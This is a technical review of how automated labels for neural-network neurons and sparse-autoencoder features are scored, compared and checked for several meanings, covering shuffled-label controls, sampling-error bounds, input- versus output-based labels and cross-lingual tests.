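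Using that rule requires knowing how many marks the non-activating texts have, so Chen also tried a rule that answers "yes" to any text with fewer marks than the most-marked text in the run. Chen fixed this rule before testing it on 500 more features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On a small set of runs from the model Gemma-2-2B, the difference was too uncertain to show which did better. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring code. The code also reproduced the stored order of the items in all 2,030 runs, which is good evidence that the rebuilt marks are correct.

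Simulation tests contain similar clues. On Neuronpedia's short snippets, predicting activity only on the middle token gives an average correlation of 0.732. OpenAI's published test sets list each neuron's five most activating texts first. A rule that predicts constant activity throughout those five texts scores 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160 on the same neurons.

None of this proves that the language models used the clues. GPT-4, for example, was never given the order of OpenAI's texts. To test the fuzzing clue, Chen gave each non-activating text the same marks as an activating one. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance, but the score from Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, so Llama evidently wasn't counting marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used a different clue, the position of the marks. It accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when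 their middle token was unmarked, although those texts may have been harder to judge.

### The shuffled-label control

A more direct check is to keep the test items and replace each label with one from another feature. If the score hardly changes, it wasn't measuring the label.

Chen ran this control on 49 features, using new 64-token passages of web text in which the peak activation could fall anywhere. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its average simulation score was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. On these passages, almost all of the score depended on having the right feature's label.

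Passing the control is easier than choosing between two plausible labels, because a label from a random feature is usually far off. A scorer could pass by distinguishing "legal documents" from "names of rivers" and still be unable to distinguish "legal documents" from "contracts".

Clues in the test items matter less when comparing labels than when judging a single score. If both labels are tested on the same items, a clue can raise both scores without favouring either label. It could still shrink the gap between the scores, because a scorer that gets most answers from the clue relies less on the label.

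Chen tested whether such clues change which features score highest, and did not find that they do. Jev's scores on the stored snippets and on the new passages had a rank correlation of 0.732. They also correlated with the position clue, but less strongly. The published orderings of features might therefore be sound, but this evidence is weak. When Chen planted a position clue, the test did not detect it, but the clue had barely changed the ranking, so it is unknown whether the test would detect one that did.

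Chen also tried choosing the label with the higher score. Neuronpedia had 105 labels for the 49 features, usually two per feature, and Jev scored all of them on both sets of texts. The same label scored highest on both sets for 36 features, compared with about 23 expected by chance. When Chen split each set in half, the highest-scoring label differed between the halves for 25% of features in one set and 31% in the other. With a few dozen texts at most, choosing the higher-scoring label is better than choosing at random, but a different sample of texts would often change the choice.

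Average scores over many features are somewhat more informative about the labelers. GPT-4o-mini's labels scored higher on average than those of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, by 0.098 on the stored snippets and 0.062 on the new passages. But on the new passages they scored higher for only 30 of the 49 features, which is within the range of chance. A labeler's better average is a poor reason to prefer its label for a particular feature.

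### High-scoring labels that fail stricter tests

A label can describe a feature badly even when its score is high and does depend on the label. Few of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues took 300 that did and tested each one on sentences generated from the label and on sentences containing words that activated the neuron.

The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50, so on average the neurons stayed inactive on about a third of the words that fit their labels, and half of the words that activated the neurons didn't fit the labels. A neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

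Among these 300 labels, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score from the stricter test, so choosing the label with 0.9 over the one with 0.8 would not have helped. Simulation scores may still be useful in general, because all these labels came from the top of the range, and a correlation can vanish within such a narrow band even if a score of 0.8 is much better than one of 0.2. The stricter test also counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI's test gave most weight to the strongest activations, so some of the missed words may have activated the neurons only faintly.

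Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels are any guide to what the neurons do. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model continues with 2024. The researchers replaced the activations of some neurons with the values those neurons have when the prompt contains 2000 instead of 2023. If the neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001.

Tests of this kind covered numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen neurons. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did better than random. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words did much better than either group, so the model did contain neurons that affected the answer, but the labels were a poor guide to them.

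The labels weren't written to pass this second test, since the labeler saw only when each neuron was active. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that evidence about when a feature is active generally can't determine what changing the feature does. A higher simulation or detection score therefore can't settle which of two labels correctly describes a feature's effect on the output.

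### When is a score gap evidence?

A fair comparison tests both labels on the same texts. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using texts that the labelers haven't seen. The texts also have to include cases where the labels make different predictions, like the birthday invitation and the lease clause for the "party" feature, because texts on which both labels predict the same thing leave them tied, however many there are.

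The score must fall when a label is too broad and when it is too narrow, which rules out recall or precision alone. It must also depend on the label. Chen's condition for this is

$$\text{score with the real label} \;>\; \text{best label-free rule} \;\ge\; \text{score with a shuffled label}$$

where all three scores come from the same items. A label that wins with 0.84 on Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing items fails the first half of this condition, because counting marks scores higher.

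Then the gap has to be larger than chance would produce. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on sampling error for several scores. If a researcher measures the accuracy of $m$ labels on $n$ random items, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every measured accuracy is within

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

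of its true value. A gap of more than $2r$ therefore guarantees, at that level of confidence, that the higher-scoring label really is more accurate. For two labels and 95% confidence, the required gap is 0.66 with 20 items, 0.21 with 200 and 0.07 with 2,000.

These limits hold in the worst case, and a paired comparison can detect smaller gaps. Suppose one label gets 15 of 20 texts right and the other gets 12, a gap in accuracy of 0.15. If they differ on five texts and the first label is right on four of those, the result is unremarkable, because a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 38% of the time. With ten times as many texts and the same proportions, the gap would still be 0.15, but the split would be 40 to 10, and a fair coin would produce one at least that uneven less than once in 10,000 tries.

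By the same kind of calculation, estimating an AUC takes more data for rare features, with about 250 times as many random items needed when the label fits one input in 1,000 as when it fits half of them.

Yan and colleagues also offer a way to avoid naming a winner too soon. They resample the test items 100 times, with repeats allowed, and record which label wins each round. Starting with the most frequent winner, they keep adding labels until the kept labels account for at least 95 of the 100 wins. If one of two labels wins 70 rounds and the other 30, both stay. They developed the method for image models and lists of candidate concepts, but it works for any two labels with scores on the same items.

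Resampling and larger samples address only chance variation in which examples were drawn. If a score favours broad labels, more data will make the wrong choice look more certain. Resampling one collection also can't show whether the result would hold on another collection or with different wording of the labels. A researcher can check both by repeating the comparison on a new collection and with paraphrases of each label. If paraphrasing alone changes which label scores higher, the gap between the scores is not evidence about the feature.

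Even a gap that remains after all this shows only which of the two labels better predicts the feature's activity. For a neuron that detects pets, "dog" would reliably score higher than "animal" on IoU, even though the neuron also responds to cats.

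## How far do labelers disagree, and how much of it comes from the labelers?

Most published comparisons of labelers report whose labels score higher on average, which reveals little about how often the labelers agree. If two labelers each label 60 of the same 100 features correctly, the number they both label correctly could be anywhere from 20 to 60. To measure agreement, researchers have to compare the labels one feature at a time, and few studies seem to do this.

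### The CoSy benchmark

CoSy, Kopf and colleagues' benchmark for image labelers, measures average quality. For each label, an image generator makes 50 pictures from a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label. The network under study processes these pictures and a set of ordinary control photographs. The benchmark then compares the neuron's activations on the two sets using AUC and the difference in mean activation, divided by the standard deviation on the control photographs.

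The benchmark at least separates correct labels from random ones. For final-layer neurons in four networks, the correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random class names.

Kopf and colleagues then labeled 50 random neurons in the second-to-last layer of each of six networks, four trained on photographs of objects and two on photographs of scenes. In each cell, the first figure is the average AUC and the second is the average mean activation difference.

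| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (objects) | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
| ResNet50 (objects) | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16 (objects) | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (objects) | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet161 (scenes) | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
| ResNet50 (scenes) | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

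MILAN comes last everywhere. On three of the six networks, the order of the other two depends on the metric, with INVERT higher on AUC and CLIP-Dissect higher on mean activation difference. INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, which may give it an advantage on that metric. Several of the gaps are also too small to mean much with 50 neurons.

In a second experiment, Kopf and colleagues added FALCON and compared the labelers on five layers of ResNet18. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT scored much higher in all five layers than MILAN and FALCON, whose AUCs were about 0.5, which is chance. All the labelers did worse in the earlier layers. FALCON was at a disadvantage because Kopf and colleagues removed its cutoffs, which would have left most of these neurons unlabeled. With the cutoffs, it accepts only 7 neurons in layer 2, 5 in layer 3 and 15 in layer 4. Even on those 27 neurons, it scored below CLIP-Dissect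 and INVERT.

Part of MILAN's low score may come from the image generator. MILAN often produces labels such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing", which are hard to turn into images. If a neuron has no clear pattern, "nothing" could be a reasonable answer, but the benchmark cannot reward it.

A bigger problem is that both metrics fail NeuronEval's missing labels test. For the neuron that responds to cats and cars, "cat" and "car" could both score close to 1. Two labelers could therefore both get top scores on this benchmark while giving different labels to every neuron of this kind. INVERT couldn't have returned "cat OR car" because Kopf and colleagues limited it to single concepts.

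### Comparing labels one neuron at a time

Kopf and colleagues show all four labels side by side for four neurons. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect gave one neuron the same label, and their labels for two others named visually similar things. All four labels for the fourth neuron were very different. Four hand-picked neurons can't establish how often the methods disagree, and INVERT and CLIP-Dissect were more likely to agree because both used the same 50,000 images and CLIP-Dissect's word list included the names of the classes in the dataset.

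Hoang and colleagues provide a more revealing comparison, since they labeled neurons whose correct names are known. These are final-layer neurons of a ResNet50 that sorts the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection, into 1,000 classes. FALCON produced an interpretable label for 11 of the first 100 neurons, and Hoang and colleagues' GPT-4V labeler did so for 99. They print both labels for six neurons:

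| Correct class | FALCON | GPT-4V labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Komodo dragon | iguana, grass, face | reptiles |
| Indian cobra | snake, head, carpet | snakes |
| harvestman | people, person, harvestman | spiders |
| scorpion | swatch, carpet, iii | scorpions |
| toucan | parrot, yellow, head | toucans |
| red merganser | water, baby, march | waterfowl |

Each of these neurons was trained to detect one class, so multiple meanings probably don't explain why the labels differ. The labelers make different kinds of error. FALCON mixes the animal with its surroundings, such as grass, carpet and water, while the GPT-4V labeler tends to name a broader group than the class. Only FALCON produces the word "harvestman". The other labeler's "spiders" is wrong because harvestmen are a separate order of arachnids. However, Hoang and colleagues chose these examples to promote their own labeler, and final-layer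 neurons are probably the easiest to name.

Earlier sections gave figures for language models from SAEVerbalizer and van der Ben and colleagues, but the measures are too different to combine into one rate of disagreement. Kim and colleagues calculated a consensus score for each of 16,384 features, but used the scores to guide experts through individual features, not to estimate how often labelers agree.

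### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

The most informative feature-by-feature comparison gives the same labeler different evidence. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini label features from three kinds of evidence. The first was the usual set of activating texts.

The second comes from the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}$. A language model ends with a matrix $W_U$ that turns its final activations into a score for every token it could produce next. Applying that matrix to the feature's direction gives

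$$\mathbf{w}=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v})$$

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. The highest entries in $\mathbf{w}$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most, and the lowest entries to those it suppresses. GPT-4o mini received the top and bottom 50.

The third kind is an experiment. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on 32 random prompts with the feature fixed at a high value, and listed the tokens whose scores changed most.

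Two labels for the same feature can differ and both be correct. For example, one feature is active on phrases about bidding and competition, such as "a full out bidding war", and promotes the token "war" in several spellings and languages. A label based on the activating texts is about bids and offers in a competitive context, while a label based on the promoted tokens is "war". The first describes the feature's input and the second its output. These can differ because a language model predicts the next token, so a feature can detect a context, here a business contest, and raise the probability of a word that often follows in that context. An SAE learns separate weights for a feature's input and output, and its training doesn't require one short phrase to fit both.

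Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether each label described the inputs that activate the feature and, separately, the feature's effect on the model's output. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. In the output test, they amplified the feature while the model generated text, then did the same with two random features. A judge read the label and picked which of the three sets of texts it matched, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

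The next table gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test and then the output test. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer revises in turn, and MLPs are blocks within each layer.

| Evidence for the label | Gemma-2 residual stream SAE | Gemma-2 MLP SAE | Llama-3.1 residual stream SAE | Llama-3.1 Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
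| Tokens the direction promotes | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Tokens changed by amplifying | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three kinds in one prompt | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| The three labels joined together | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

On Gemma's MLP features, labels from activating texts did barely better than guessing on the output test. Labels from output evidence usually did better on the output test and worse on the input test. The Llama SAE is a partial exception, because its labels from activating texts did about as well on the output test as the better of the two kinds of output-based labels.

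Combining the evidence gave the best results on all three kinds of SAE feature. This makes sense for a feature like the bidding one, where "bidding" describes only the trigger and "war" only the effect, so a label that mentions both can pass both tests. Labels from a single prompt with all the evidence tended to do better on inputs, while joining the finished labels did best on outputs.

Some of the gain may come from length. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer, more informative label gives the sentence writer more chances to include an activating word. On individual neurons, combining labels didn't give the best results. The best input result, 89.8%, came from a method that writes several labels from activating texts and keeps the one with the highest simulation score. The best output result, 45.8%, came from the promoted tokens alone, though its lead over the joined labels is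 within the margin of error.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured agreement by reading pairs of labels for 100 Gemma-2 SAE features. In each pair, one label came from activating texts and the other from promoted tokens. They considered only labels that had passed both tests, which removed many obvious mistakes.

| Relation between the two labels | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Both about genres such as horror and fantasy |
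| Two aspects that fit together | 23% | Political events and milestones; units of time |
| Output label is more general | 23% | Bird species and wildlife; birdwatching |
| No clear relation | 13% | Notable places and organisations; self-reflection and purpose |

Even when the same labeler wrote both labels and both had passed the same tests, fewer than half of the pairs matched. Most of the other pairs were still compatible. The people who proposed the output-based methods sorted the pairs by their own judgement, and a stricter reader might move some pairs from "fit together" to "no clear relation".

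Sometimes an input-based labeler has nothing to describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia lists as never active and wrote prompts based on the features' output evidence. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features.

### When equal scores are uninformative

An informal experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 also kept the labeler the same and changed the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled 40 SAE features from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, first from each feature's five most activating texts, then from written descriptions of Gemma's internal state at the point in each text where the feature was most active. A separate tool that translates activations into ordinary language wrote the descriptions.

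On detection and fuzzing, both sets of labels averaged close to chance. On an embedding test, about 40% of the labels were closer to non-activating texts than to activating ones. These results don't show that the two kinds of evidence are equally good, because a test can't separate better labels from worse ones when every label scores near the bottom, and two labels can have the same low score for unrelated reasons.

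For one feature, labeling from the texts produced a label about Redbubble, a site that sells printed goods, while labeling from the descriptions produced one about guides to selling products online. The three strongest examples mentioned Redbubble, but neither label fits two examples further down the list, a note about a software fix and an article about an Indian bandit. The labeler saw only the top five texts, and the test used the next ten. The scores could therefore be low because the label missed the feature's weaker activity, or because that activity has no pattern.

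### Are labelers biased towards topics or broad names?

In the forum experiment, the same model wrote labels from the descriptions and from the texts. Its labels from the descriptions tended to be about sentence structure, such as phrases that need completing, while its labels from the texts tended to name particular words, suffixes or symbols. A researcher who didn't know that one model wrote both sets could easily mistake this effect of the evidence for a difference between two labelers' habits.

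Labelers seem to differ in how broad their labels are. When Hoang and colleagues compared their GPT-4V labeler with MILAN on 512 neurons of a CLIP model, MILAN labeled 168 of them "text". For many of those, the GPT-4V labeler gave the specific word that activated the neuron, or a subject such as video games. The Dart feature from *SAEExplainer*, which Neuronpedia labeled more broadly, is a similar case in a language model.

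Neither pattern means that a labeler is always specific or always broad. On the ImageNet classifier, the GPT-4V labeler gave the single name "sharks" to three neurons that detect great white sharks, tiger sharks and hammerheads respectively, even though it had given many different names to the neurons MILAN labeled "text". The breadth of a label probably depends on what the images have in common as well as on the labeler.

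Evidence that labelers miss spelling patterns more often than topics is weak. In Kim and colleagues' paper, one author worked with a language model to sort 233 features by what, if anything, was wrong with their labels. The labels omitted a surface pattern, such as a shared word fragment, for 16 features and a shared context, such as topic or tone, for 11. If labelers missed both equally often, a split at least this uneven would still occur more than 40% of the time. The features also weren't a random sample, because Kim and colleagues' system had selected many of them for being hard to classify.

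### Labels that hold in English and fail in Serbian

Labelers can also fail to specify which text a label holds for. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert one exactly into the other, so two versions of a sentence can differ only in script.

Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian and ran them through the language model Gemma-3-27B. The test covers features that were active on both the English sentence and a reworded Russian version, which suggests that they respond to meaning. A feature also had to have a Neuronpedia label about content, such as "Olympic athletes", not about spelling or a particular language. If such a label holds everywhere, the feature should be active on the same sentence in Serbian. The miss rate is the percentage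 of cases in which it isn't:

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original wording | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the average Serbian miss rate is 30.1%, about double the Russian rate and four times the English baseline. The ratio to English is probably too high, because Karne chose features that were active on the English and Russian sentences, and the baselines are rewordings of those sentences. Comparing the two Serbian scripts avoids this problem, since neither was used to choose the features. Features at this layer missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin, although the sentences had the same words.

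The order of the miss rates matches Karne's estimate of how common each form is in training data, with English most common and Serbian Cyrillic rarest. Karne recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence, so some of these features may have been active earlier in the sentence.

Two labelers, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite, had named the features. With Gemini's labels, the ratio between the scripts at layer 53 was 1.36. Karne takes the match with Sonnet's result as a sign that the failure lies in the features and not in either labeler. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two labelers could hardly have produced very different miss rates. The miss rate measures the feature's activity, and the label only decides whether the feature counts. Both labelers' results also come from the same pool of features and sentences, and Karne got similar ratios without filtering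 by label.

Karne also checked 60 misses by hand. The label at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the missed sentence at least partly contained the named concept in only 58%. In the other 42%, the feature had been active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that didn't contain the concept. For example, the two labelers called one feature "emergency preparedness" and "emergency preparedness and response", but it was active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. A label like this is incomplete in English too. The Serbian miss rates therefore reflect both features that respond less in Serbian and labels that never fully described the feature.

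### Separating the labeler from the evidence

The studies so far change the labeler, the evidence or both, and a crossed test can separate the two effects. Two labelers, A and B, each label the same feature from two sets of evidence, 1 and 2, which gives four labels. Suppose the "party" feature is active on the word in every sense. Set 1 contains only contracts, and set 2 only birthday invitations:

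| | Contracts | Invitations |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler A | "legal documents" | "celebrations" |
| Labeler B | "the word 'party'" | "the word 'party'" |

Reading down a column changes the labeler and keeps the evidence fixed. Reading along a row does the opposite. If $d$ is the distance between two labels (one minus their similarity), the average effects are

$$D_{\text{labeler}}=\tfrac12\big[d(A_1,B_1)+d(A_2,B_2)\big],\qquad D_{\text{evidence}}=\tfrac12\big[d(A_1,A_2)+d(B_1,B_2)\big]$$

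If any difference in meaning counts as 1, the labeler effect in this example is 1 and the evidence effect is 0.5. For both, only disagreement beyond repeat disagreement counts as an effect.

The averages can hide a pattern that is visible in the individual cells. Here only labeler A's label changes with the evidence, because A labels the topic, which differs between the two sets, while B labels the word that both sets share. The disagreement therefore depends on the labeler's habit and the choice of snippets together. A researcher could miss this by comparing only "legal documents" with "celebrations" and blaming the snippets, or by looking only at the first column and blaming the labelers.

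None of the studies fills all four cells for the same features, but several fill part of the grid:

| Study | Labeler | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Ben and colleagues | Changed | Same ten texts | Average cosine of about 0.85 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Same | Different text collections | Slightly lower cosine |
| Karne | Changed | Same procedure | Similar names in the published examples |
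| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Same | Inputs or outputs | 41% of pairs similar |
| Kim and colleagues | Changed | Changed | Effects can't be separated |

Changing the text collection alters labels about as much as changing the labeler does, and switching the evidence from inputs to outputs leaves fewer than half of the label pairs similar. Much of the apparent disagreement between labelers therefore probably comes from differences in their evidence. This conclusion is tentative because the studies use different features and measures, and most of the labelers were general-purpose language models with similar instructions. Image labelers that follow different rules may disagree more.

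A full crossed test also isn't possible with some labelers. SAEVerbalizer works only from a feature's direction and CLIP-Dissect only from images, so a researcher can change the evidence within each labeler but can't give both the same evidence.

### Why biased labelers can agree

The crossed test measures differences, so it can't detect a bias that both labelers share. If A and B both named topics, each might write "legal documents" for the contracts and "celebrations" for the invitations. The labeler effect would be zero even though all four labels would be wrong.

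Suppose two labelers each label 70% of features correctly, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over ten possible wrong labels. Both are right on 49% of features and give the same wrong label on 0.9%, so when they agree, they are right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose that on 20% of features, something in the examples misleads both labelers into the same wrong label. On the rest, each is right 87.5% of the time, so each labeler's overall accuracy is still 70%. The shared bias raises their agreement from 50% to about 81% of features, but it also makes agreement less reliable, since they are right only 75% of the time when they agree.

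Labelers can come to share a bias in several ways. They are often given the same top-activating examples and similar prompts that ask for one short phrase, and they were trained on much of the same text. A labeler trained on another's labels can also reproduce the other's mistakes.

The comparison studies show signs of this. Kopf and colleagues found that all four image labelers generally named more complex things for neurons in an early layer of ResNet18 that seem to detect simple visual patterns. For 27 features in Kim and colleagues' sample, the labels from three language models missed a pattern that a person could see in the examples. These features are about 12% of a sample that overrepresents difficult features, so the rate across a whole SAE could be quite different.

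A third labeler with the same training and examples would do little to expose such errors. Evidence that none of the labelers has seen is more useful, as the Serbian test shows. Both labelers could call a feature "Olympic athletes" based on the same examples, and an auditor could not tell from either name that the feature had failed to activate on a Serbian Cyrillic sentence about a Polish skier. Karne suggests drawing the activating examples from several languages, or flagging features whose activity differs between equivalent texts, but has not tested either remedy.

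## When does disagreement mean that the feature has several meanings?

Suppose a feature is active on contracts and on recipes, and on nothing else. Contracts make up 70% of the texts that activate it, and recipes make up the other 30%. If two labelers each receive one random activating text and name its subject, they disagree whenever one gets a contract and the other a recipe. The probability of that is

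$$0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42$$

If meaning $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the activating texts, two texts drawn independently at random have different meanings with probability $1-\sum_i p_i^2$. This is 0.5 for an even split between two meanings but about 0.04 for a 98/2 split, so a rare second meaning causes little disagreement.

Labelers usually receive more than one text. If two labelers each get five random texts and name the more common subject, they disagree 27% of the time. With 21 texts each, they disagree 5% of the time, because both nearly always write "contracts". These labels are still incomplete because they leave out the recipes.

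A single labeler run twice on fresh samples would contradict itself as often as two different labelers contradict each other. Researchers would subtract this disagreement between runs when comparing labelers, but they should keep it when testing whether the feature has several meanings, because it is part of the evidence.

The disagreement can also disappear entirely. If contracts activate the feature more strongly than recipes do, the top twenty texts may all be contracts, and two labelers that receive those twenty will never disagree. A second meaning can also go unnoticed because it is rare. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, describes a neuron in GPT-2 small with a common behaviour and a rare one, in a ratio of almost 50 to 1. At that ratio, a random sample of 20 examples misses the rare behaviour 67% of the time. (Foote collected at most 100 examples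 per neuron, so the rare behaviour rests on about two texts.)

Labelers can also disagree about a feature with one meaning. For example, FALCON and the GPT-4V labeler disagreed about neurons trained to detect a single animal. Disagreement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to have several meanings.

### One neuron in three text collections

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* why labels that change with the text collection may not be good evidence that a feature has several meanings. They studied BERT, a 2018 language model that represents a sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and treated each number in the final layer as a neuron.

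Neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each collection. The top sentences from Quora were questions about what a song means. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Three labelers, each using a different collection, would have written three unrelated labels.

To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them which sets most strongly activated a neuron and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across four collections of sentences, neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

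The result was similar for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of those sets. We have no reason to expect an arbitrary mixture to represent two or three particular concepts, so the patterns must come at least partly from somewhere else.

The disagreement probably comes from how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together and the four collections in mostly separate regions. The sentences furthest along any direction in one collection are therefore often close together and share a topic, while a different group of sentences is furthest along that direction in another collection. A label based on such a group describes what its sentences share, which may have little to do with the neuron. The annotators' habits also mattered, since one found patterns in about half of the directions and another found an average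 of 1.6 patterns per direction.

*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) slightly overstates the case in concluding that none of these patterns reflects what a neuron encodes. Some neurons do track something general, although patterns that hold in only one collection are much more common. Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether a word becomes steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rises. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection. Fewer than 2% showed it in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce.

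The illusion may be weaker for SAE features. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so every collection has a top ten, even one that lacks whatever the neuron detects. An SAE feature is inactive on most text, so it might have no examples in such a collection. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to predicting one specific next token may also avoid the illusion, though it concedes that they could still mislead if all their top examples came from one kind of text.

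Comparing activation strengths is a simple precaution before concluding that a feature has several meanings. For most pairs of collections in the BERT study, the ranges of activation strength in the two top-ten lists did not overlap. If a feature is strongly active on contracts in one collection and barely active on recipes in another, the recipes may just be the closest match in the second collection.

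### Clustering the activating examples

A researcher can also check for several meanings without comparing labelers, by sorting a feature's activating examples into groups and labeling each group. PRISM, the labeler from *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, takes about 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations. It converts them to embeddings, sorts them into five clusters and has Gemini 1.5 Pro label each cluster from its 20 most activating excerpts. If the five labels have a low average cosine similarity, PRISM classifies the feature as polysemantic.

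PRISM always uses five clusters, so even a feature with one meaning gets five labels. This works if the labels are similar, as they were for one feature that received "units of time" or something close to it for almost every cluster. A co-author labeled the clusters by hand and got results broadly similar to PRISM's on how mixed the features were, but the check covered only six features.

PRISM's developers scored the labels with a version of CoSy that uses generated texts instead of images. On GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of PRISM's five labels for each neuron had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single labels. This comparison favours PRISM, because the best of five attempts usually beats a single one. Even with labels taken from other neurons, the best of five scored 0.65. The average PRISM label also scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's.

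If a neuron really has several meanings, five labels as good as OpenAI's single label would still be an improvement. On SAE features, PRISM had no clear advantage. Its best labels scored 0.57 on GPT-2 small and 0.54 on a Gemma model, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues' labels scored 0.57 and 0.58.

PRISM clusters whole excerpts of up to 512 tokens, so the clusters may reflect what the texts are about more than what activates the feature. A feature for the word "party" could easily end up with one cluster of contracts and another of birthday invitations.

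*NeuronScope* clusters explanations instead of examples. GPT-4o writes broad explanations of a neuron's top texts and splits them into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #". An algorithm then groups similar conditions, without a preset number of groups. GPT-4o revises each group's label for up to five rounds, keeping versions that better predict the neuron's activations.

This process found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two other models. The revisions raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. However, both the revised and unrevised versions used the same groups, so the improvement doesn't show whether the number of meanings is right. The neurons were the 200 most frequently active in each layer, which may respond to more things than most neurons do.

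One Llama neuron shows why it is difficult to count meanings this way. It received six final labels, all about computer code. Two of them are hard to tell apart, one for the "#" that begins a Python comment and another for the first character of a new comment line. One of the original explanations was about words like "calculate", but none of the six labels covers them. The count may depend as much on how GPT-4o phrases its explanations as on the neuron.

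### Measuring how far apart the clusters are

A numerical measure can show whether the clusters differ enough to count as separate meanings. The one in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* is for image models. It crops a neuron's top images to the relevant region, converts them to embeddings and splits these into two clusters, $V_1$ and $V_2$. With two clusters, its polysemanticity score simplifies to

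$$I_{\text{poly}}=1-\cos\Big(\sum_{\mathbf{v}\in V_1}\mathbf{v},\;\sum_{\mathbf{v}\in V_2}\mathbf{v}\Big)$$

A companion score, clarity, is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of images. (It is unrelated to the clarity score in FADE.) Suppose a neuron has 30 top images, split 21 to 9, and that images have a similarity of 0.8 if they share a meaning and 0.2 if they don't. The formulas then give:

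| Top images | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Two meanings, split 70/30 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| No shared meaning | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The two scores together separate all three cases, while clarity alone would only rank them. With real data, the polysemanticity scores in the first and last rows would be higher, because a clustering algorithm looks for the split that makes the groups most different.

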